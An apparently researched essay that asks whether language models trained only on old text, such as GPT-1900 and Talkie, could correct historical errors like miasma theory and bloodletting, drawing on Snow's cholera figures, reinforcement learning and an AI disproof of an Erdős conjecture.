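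The evidence concerned light, heat radiation and gravity. A dim violet light can knock electrons out of a metal when a bright red one cannot, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Classical theory also predicted that a hot object would give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Physicists solved both problems by supposing that energy comes in separate packets, or quanta. For gravity, Hla used Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell whether he feels gravity or the lift accelerating upwards.

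GPT-1900 occasionally came close to modern physics. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) that the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is not far from the idea of quanta. But most of its answers failed, and they tended to imitate the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Its account of gravity resembled the theory of the ether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed filled space and carried light.

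GPT-1900 leaned towards classical ideas before any fine-tuning, and further training on physics texts strengthened this preference, as one would expect from Krestnikov's experiments with coherent errors. More text from the same period would not have corrected this, because physicists before 1900 largely agreed with one another, and a model that learned to predict them better would also predict their mistakes better.

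The successes are harder to interpret. A modern language model graded the answers, and it may have counted a vague phrase about pulses as quantum physics because it was trained on the subject. The lift also reveals much of the answer, because noticing that it mattered was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Later knowledge could also have entered during training. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's question-and-answer training used text that modern models had written freely. A model card by mhla, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, adds that the standard version "includes some post-1900 data", and describes a stricter version that starts from a separate model without that data. Hla interprets the results cautiously, which is appropriate given only one suggestive phrase among many failures.

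### What vintage models have to say about disease

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model trained only on old text on the subject of humours, miasma or germs, or to have given one the evidence that overturned a medical theory. Breen imagined a debate about one patient between a Galenic physician and doctors from later periods, but did not run it.

The nearest result was accidental. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875, about 7% of them medical. Prompted with the word "computer", the model described an enlarged right lung full of pus. They suggest that it linked computing to statistics, statistics to death records, and death records to diseased lungs. A simpler explanation is that the model was weak and produced a common kind of medical sentence in response to an unfamiliar word. TimeCapsule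 recalled no events correctly in the test by Luo and colleagues, so this answer is not evidence of what its corpus implied about disease.

Most existing models are also trained on text that is too recent for the famous cases. TimeCapsule's training period includes Snow's book and Farr's change of mind, and TypewriterLM's includes Koch's work. But two of the models would suit studies of other errors.

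The training text for the strict version of GPT-1900 ends seven years before Holst and Frølich gave guinea pigs scurvy. The period it covers includes the navy's success with lemons, the later failures of lime juice and the theory that tainted meat caused the disease. A tester could describe the guinea pig experiment to the model and see whether it became less likely to attribute scurvy to the meat.

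Talkie's training text ends after Painter had settled on 48 human chromosomes and 26 years before Tjio and Levan counted 46. A tester could first check whether the model gives 48 as the number. The tester could then describe a clearer method that repeatedly shows 46, and ask whether two chromosomes are missing or the textbooks are wrong. The researchers who set aside their liver cells had to choose between the same two explanations.

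### The experiment that is missing

For miasma theory, somebody would have to train a new model on text up to the end of 1848, the year before Snow first published his theory of how cholera spreads. The corpus would cover the cholera epidemic of 1832 and the sanitary movement's early reports, but it would be much smaller than Talkie's, although Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text in all.

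The experimenter would first measure the probability the model assigns to each explanation of cholera. To make the measurement fair, they would word each explanation in several ways, at similar length and in the language of the time, and add up the probabilities of its wordings. They would then show the model Farr's figures on the height of the ground, which fit both theories, and measure again. Finally, they would show it Snow's death rates for the customers of the two water companies, explain how the pipes ran through the same streets, and measure a third time. A model that can use this comparison should shift towards the water explanation, and by more than it did after Farr's figures.

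A prompt that keeps mentioning water makes further mentions of water more likely, so a model would shift somewhat towards dirty water as the cause even if it ignored the figures. Reversing the figures, so that the customers with cleaner water die more often, would reveal this, because such a model would still shift the same way.

The model would learn all this from other people's reports, as nearly every doctor in the 1850s did. The experiment would therefore test whether a record of good contact with the world can correct a reader who has learned the wrong theory. It could not show what Victorian doctors would have concluded, since they also had reputations to protect and patients to face.

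### Too weak to reason, or unable to test

If the model kept blaming disease on foul air, its small size would be an obvious possible cause. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 got 23.9% on a set of hard school science questions. Most of these have four possible answers, so it did no better than guessing, and its failure to find relativity is very weak evidence about whether old text can lead to new physics. Size is not the only weakness, since Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only slightly more parameters, got 51.6%. Qwen3-4B had far more text to learn from, and the questions are in modern English on subjects that modern text covers well.

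A few controls would help to identify the cause of a failure:

- Ask which company's customers died more often. A model that cannot answer has not understood the figures, so its views on cholera are beside the point.
- Give it the same figures for an invented illness and two flour merchants. If it blames the flour but not the water, the old theory is getting in the way.
- Repeat the test on a model of the same size whose text runs to 1913. If that model cannot explain cholera either, although its text includes the correction, the likely cause is weakness.

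The last comparison is hard to make exactly. Yakura and colleagues point out that every available model differs from a vintage one in more than its cutoff, and Talkie's twin, for example, also differs in subject matter and text quality. Liu's small models come closest because they share an architecture and training method. But a later cutoff still means more text, so an experimenter would have to discard some of it to keep the amounts equal.

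Lack of testing is a different handicap, and a larger model would still have it. Even a very capable model could reasonably make the mistake of attributing the deaths to the air if it saw only Farr's figures. An experimenter could measure the effect of this handicap by letting a second copy of the model request comparisons, such as the deaths in two groups of houses on the same street, and supplying the answers from Snow's records. If only the second copy found the cause, lack of testing would explain the first copy's failure. If the model failed even when given Snow's comparison, there would be some other reason.

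Albert, a system built by the British government's research funding agency, ARIA (2026), could be adapted for this purpose. It uses instruments to investigate simulated worlds whose physics, chemistry and biology follow different laws from ours. Those laws aren't in a model's training text, so the designers can let a capable modern model run tests without giving it the answer. They could then remove the instruments and provide only written reports from the same world.

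Even a large number of observations may not be enough on their own. *Science and Technology Daily* also describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. It had many outcomes to learn from but could not experiment by moving a planet.

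Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, offers a third explanation for such failures. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising, and he could not deduce its starting assumptions because his deductions began from them. Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for the leap from experience to new assumptions, and that models which simulate the physical world might provide one. If he is right, a much larger GPT-1900 would fail too. His claim has looked less secure since May 2026, when an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

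The cholera test requires much less of a model than coming up with general relativity does, because the experimenter supplies both explanations and the model only has to recognise which one the death rates support. An inability to invent new explanations would therefore not account for failure.

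## What the historical cases imply for a learner that cannot test what it reads

A medical student in 1700 learned from books that bleeding cures fever, and then spent his working life among feverish patients. A language model in pretraining reads far more than he did and never meets a patient. Several researchers have concluded that such a model cannot escape the errors it inherits. In steps, their argument is this:

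1. A corpus can contain the same coherent error for centuries.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus, so it rewards the model for repeating the error.
3. The model has only the corpus, so it cannot discover that the error is an error.
4. Correcting the error therefore requires contact with the world.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), specialists in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they suggest that a model trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results.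 They argue that even a sophisticated model will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" if it cannot do the same.

Sutton was blunter in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel suggested that text could at least give a model useful starting beliefs, which experience would then correct. Sutton replied that a starting belief has to be a guess about some truth, and that in predicting text "there's no ground truth." This is a fair objection to pretraining on its own, but it is much weaker once developers add a task whose outcome they can check, because the starting beliefs then help or hinder the model in getting that outcome right.

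Patel also mentioned Arctic seal hunting. Finding, killing and safely preparing a seal takes many steps, and no newcomer could reason them all out, so he has to imitate his elders before he can improve on anything. Sutton agreed, but thought such learning was a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, ask how a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 would respond to Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all the astronomy in its training text would come from Aristotle, Ptolemy and their followers, whose methods predicted the planets' positions well. Felin and Holweg expect the model to call Galileo deluded. They think it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, the most respected observer of the previous generation, and would have no way to tell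 which of the two unusual beliefs was correct.

Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also dismissed powered flight. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew a few weeks later. A reader who gave more weight to eminent sources would have been even more confident in the wrong answer.

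Felin and Holweg conclude that new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the evidence. They admit that they chose an example, the Wright brothers, in which such a belief turned out to be right. Many doctors kept bleeding patients despite discouraging figures, and their persistence produced no discovery. The Wrights differed because they tested their ideas, so their example is better evidence for experimenting than for defying the evidence. They also had a good deal of help from text, since they studied the notebooks and data of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who died in a crash in 1896.

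In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue that a language model is a tool that gives people access to what others have learned, like writing, print and the library catalogue, rather than a mind that is good or bad at finding things out. Such tools are useful only because somebody perceives the world, acts on it and revises beliefs in response. On this view, a model that repeats an old error is like a printing press that reprints one, and the people who use the model have to correct the error.

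Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tried to test the distinction. One problem asked how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a stove and a teapot with a round bottom. The ruler is the object most associated with a compass, but only the teapot could be used to draw the circle. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in 85% of such problems. Among the models they tested, text-davinci-003 chose it in 9% and GPT-4 in 76%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that language alone may not be enough for this kind of invention. Those models are now several generations old, and the large difference between two models from the same company already suggested that the children's lead was not permanent.

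### What training on a false text rewards

The history supports the claim that an error can dominate a corpus for centuries, though seldom without some dissent. Greek physicians were already arguing about bleeding in Galen's time, but the older medical books contained no usable test of it. A model trained on text up to 1700 would have van Helmont's challenge to test bleeding on patients divided by lot, but no result from it, and perhaps al-Razi's comparison, which favoured bleeding. A careful reader of that corpus could have discovered that nobody had properly tested the treatment, but not that it did harm.

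Training rewards a model for repeating the error only when the text it is predicting repeats it. Shalizi (2025) explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that training is designed to reproduce the distribution of text in the corpus, and that a prompt selects part of that distribution. Training rewards the model for predicting water after "Dr Snow maintains that cholera spreads by", and foul air after the opening of a Board of Health report. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning both theories and who held each.

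But training a model to predict text gives no extra reward for the true view. A model that corrected Galen's mistakes while predicting a page of Galen would score worse than one that reproduced them. The small models trained on consistent false mathematics provide direct evidence of this, since they mostly showed no preference for the correct answer. The danger of repeating a false belief is greatest when a user asks a question without naming an author, because the model is then most likely to answer with the most common view in the corpus. A correct view can be rare, as Snow's theory was in 1855. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations.

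Developers then adjust the model, often by having people rate its answers. Silver and Sutton object that a rater usually judges advice before anyone has seen its consequences. Edinburgh physicians hired as raters in 1820 would have rewarded a model for recommending bleeding and penalized it for suggesting that a fever patient might do as well without bleeding. Such ratings are more testimony, so they can make a model more polite or more orthodox, but they correct a medical error only if the raters already know it is an error.

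### A corpus from 1855

Suppose a corpus ending in 1855 contains 1,000 texts on the cause of cholera. In 990 the author blames the air, and in the other 10 the author blames water. One of the 10 is Snow's book, which includes a table of deaths in houses supplied by two water companies.

A learner that only copies frequencies would answer "foul air" 99 times in 100 when asked what causes cholera. It might also correctly report Snow's figures of 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the Lambeth company. But it would not use these figures to correct its answer about the cause, because Snow's table is one text in a thousand and the learner gives each text the same weight.

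A learner that weighs evidence would first work out what the table would look like if the water made no difference. Lambeth supplied 39% of the houses, so about 537 of the 1,361 deaths should have been in Lambeth houses. Snow found 98. Chance cannot explain such a large gap, but some other difference between the two companies' customers might explain it, or Snow might have assigned houses to the wrong company.

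The rule for combining such evidence with an earlier belief is

odds after = odds before × *P*(table | water spreads cholera) / *P*(table | it does not)

The probabilities have to be judgements. Suppose a gap this large had a one-in-two chance of appearing if water spread the disease, and a one-in-fifty chance if it did not. The table then multiplies the odds in favour of water by 25. In his review of Snow's book, Parkes objected that the companies' territories differed in more than their water. A reader who took this seriously might give such a gap a one-in-ten chance of appearing even if water was harmless, and would then multiply the odds by only 5.

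| Belief in water before reading the table | Belief afterwards, trusting the comparison | Belief afterwards, sharing Parkes's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 74% | 36% |
| 50% | 96% | 83% |

The reader's starting belief matters as much as Snow's table. A reader who bases it on the number of texts gives water a 1% chance of being the cause, and still thinks air is more likely after seeing Snow's figures. But counting texts this way is a mistake. The agreement of 990 doctors would deserve great weight if each had investigated an epidemic separately, but most of them had read the same official reports and the same few lectures. Farr's law of elevation should also count for little, because both theories predicted the pattern. A reader who counted only the separate investigations that could have distinguished air from water as the cause would begin much closer to even odds.

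A strong starting belief can be rational. In Cowen's interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik points out that someone whose long experience supports a theory should demand a lot of evidence before giving it up. She thinks science does well when some people lean towards the established theory and others towards the new evidence. Every copy of one language model starts with the same beliefs, so a million copies would lack that variety unless somebody built it in.

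In 1855, even a model that read perfectly could not have answered Parkes's objection. That required death rates for each water company within each sub-district, which Snow did not publish until 1856. The model could have worked out from the review and the book that these rates were missing and which way each theory predicted they would come out, but it could not have obtained them. It also could not have ruled out Farr's later suggestion that the poison reached people's lungs as vapour from their cisterns and taps.

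The doctors who read John Snow's book on cholera were in much the same position as a learner that cannot test what it reads. They had not gone door to door in Kennington as Snow had, so they had to decide how far to trust his account. Most continued to believe that bad air caused the disease. Someone had to test miasma theory against the world before anyone could correct it, but that did not have to be the person or machine whose belief needed correcting. The last step of the argument confuses the need for someone to do the testing with a need for the learner to do it.

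The Galileo example is open to the same reply. By 1633 the corpus would have included his reports that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, which cannot happen in Ptolemy's system. A reader could have given up Ptolemy's system on this evidence but could not have settled on Galileo's, because the same phases occur in Brahe's system, where the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. In 1616 the Inquisition's own advisers, who could have looked through a telescope, called the Sun-centred theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy". The Vatican Observatory notes that this phrase closely resembles the verdict Felin and Holweg expect from their model.

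### What wide reading can reveal

A language model draws on more traditions than any physician did, and it may detect where they disagree. Farrell and colleagues suggest using this deliberately, by having models with different perspectives debate or by searching for connections no single reader would have come across. If a model were trained only on European medical books, almost all its sources would recommend bleeding. Adding anthropologists' accounts would bring in many peoples with no record of the practice, who presumably recovered from fevers too.

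When sources contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement can also mislead. Peoples on every inhabited continent have practised bloodletting, and many of them probably came up with it independently. Their agreement adds very little evidence that bloodletting works if the same experience misled them all, because most sick people get better whatever is done to them.

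Readers can sometimes refute a theory by arithmetic. Harvey refuted Galen's theory that the body continually makes new blood from food by showing that nobody eats enough to make as much blood as the heart pumps. Once somebody had measured a heart, anyone with the figures could have done the calculation at a desk, and so could a capable model. Harvey went on recommending bleeding for fever because the claim that it helps, unlike Galen's theory, did not conflict with facts that every reader knew.

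Tests of astrology are an intermediate case. Felin and Holweg think a model could not tell Brahe's mistaken belief from Galileo's correct one, but a reader could check how often astrologers were right if the corpus dated both their predictions and the events. The reader would have to allow for failures that nobody wrote down. In the Chinese predictions of unborn babies' sex, this bias is detectable because about half of guesses come true by chance, so a much higher recorded success rate would suggest that failures are missing. For most astrological predictions, the reader would not know what success rate to expect by chance.

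### The physicians who had patients

Sutton told Patel how a learner should proceed: "You try things, you see what works." Physicians who bled their patients did this. They had a goal, acted, and saw the result within days. This suggests that contact with the world is not enough, because otherwise they should have corrected Galen long before 1800.

They mostly had the weakest grade of contact, seeing outcomes without a comparison. Silver and Sutton are more careful than Sutton's remark suggests, since their account of scientific progress includes experiments. But one of their examples shows how easily a learner with real feedback could go wrong. They propose a health assistant whose reward comes from measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily activity. In 1817, Edinburgh doctors found that bleeding slowed a fever patient's pulse and let a delirious one sleep. An assistant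 rewarded for a lower heart rate and more sleep might have learned to bleed people.

More measurements, especially of deaths, would help, but the assistant would still need to know what happens to similar patients it treats differently. Here a reinforcement learner has an advantage over a Victorian doctor. It has to try more than one action to learn at all, and if it picks some at random, it creates a comparison group. How much this helps depends on how often it departs from its usual choice. If bleeding did as much harm in pneumonia as the combined nineteenth-century figures suggest, a trial that bled a random half of its patients would need about 840 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. An assistant that bled all but a random 5% would need about 3,700.

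No single physician treated that many cases of pneumonia under comparable conditions, but a system used in hundreds of hospitals would encounter them within months. It would also be experimenting on patients, who would have to agree to it. Doctors would have to be willing to let a machine assign treatments by lot, and Van Helmont's opponents were unwilling to have treatments assigned that way even without a machine.

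The failures at the bedside therefore weaken part of the argument, because they show that a learner can act, observe and collect rewards for a lifetime and still keep a false belief. Laboratory participants who treated imaginary patients with a useless medicine kept a false belief too. But the failures also strengthen another part of the argument. They suggest that if people who treated patients needed comparisons to find the truth, a model with no patients or comparisons of its own depends entirely on someone else having made those comparisons and written them down.

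### Learners that can check their answers

Developers train most current models on text and also on tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing programs that must pass tests and solving math problems with known answers. On these tasks, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether it resembles what people usually write. A model that learned a common algebra mistake from its training text will lose reward each time it repeats the mistake.

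Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language. A separate checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then produced 100 million more by testing its attempts against the checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from what people had written, much as Patel's hunters learn from their elders, and the checker then corrected it.

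Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case. Working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, he said, while the empirical world "has to be learned". In May 2026 an AI system overturned a long-standing belief in mathematics without needing to observe anything.

### A belief that fell in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) states the conjecture more exactly, saying that for every positive *ε*, the number of pairs never exceeds *n*^(1+*ε*) when *n* is large enough. According to Smithsonian Magazine, most mathematicians assumed for the next 80 years that Erdős was right. A model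 that copied the majority view in its corpus would have repeated that assumption.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model built its points from number systems that extend the ordinary fractions, and the new step was to let the size of the extension grow without limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026) gives a version that mathematicians have checked by hand, simplified and made somewhat more general. Senger reports that the mathematician Will Sawin then found an explicit figure of at least *C* × *n*^1.014114 pairs, for some fixed number *C*. The best known upper limit is still about *n*^(4/3), which leaves a wide gap.

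Experience could never have corrected this belief. With Sawin's exponent, the number of pairs per point grows as *n*^0.014114, so it doubles only when the number of points becomes about two thousand billion billion times larger. Anyone who drew points and counted pairs would have found Erdős's guess confirmed every time. Mathematicians also had reason to hope he was right. Experts told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a proof would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights that apply elsewhere. The model used known tools that had not been applied to this problem before.

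An AI system has now solved a mathematical problem that had been open for nearly 80 years. This counts against the claim that a system trained largely on human text can only repeat what people already think. In 2024 Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model cannot solve new problems, though they allowed that future systems might be different.

The mathematicians' mistake was also easier to correct than Galen's because they called Erdős's belief a conjecture. Any reader, human or machine, could see that it was unproved, and could compile a list of other unproved claims in geometry from the textbooks. Galen and his followers did not mark bleeding as untested, and the medical books of 1800 describe untested treatments as confidently as sound ones.

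### Why a proof cannot show whether bleeding works

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises. If an excess of blood causes fever, opening a vein removes the excess, and removing the cause of an illness cures it, then opening a vein cures fever. A checker would accept this argument, but the treatment would not help the patient because the first premise is false. Zahavy similarly argues that logical consistency alone could not have picked out Einstein's assumptions.

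Medical premises are facts about bodies that somebody has to discover. Where the test is quick and safe, a model might do much of this itself. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that runs its own laboratory experiments with a robotic arm. Such an agent could have used guinea pigs to test the acid theory of scurvy, the tainted-meat theory and the two kinds of citrus fruit in a season. But if it had used dogs or frogs, which do not get scurvy, it would have got clean, repeatable results that had nothing to do with the disease.

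Other medical questions can't be checked quickly. Sudden infant deaths were too rare for one doctor to see a pattern in them, and no one could ethically assign babies to sleep on their fronts to find out how many would die. A learner whose rewards depend on such outcomes gets rewards too rarely and has to rely on records that other people kept for other reasons. It might analyze those records better than the people who kept them. A model given Carpenter's and Froggatt's figures in 1970 could have pooled them in an afternoon and recommended collecting more, which nobody was doing.

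However well it reasons, a learner cannot work out from the nineteenth-century hospital reports how much harm bleeding did in pneumonia. Doctors could have drawn lots to decide which patients to bleed, but they never did, so the necessary figures do not exist.
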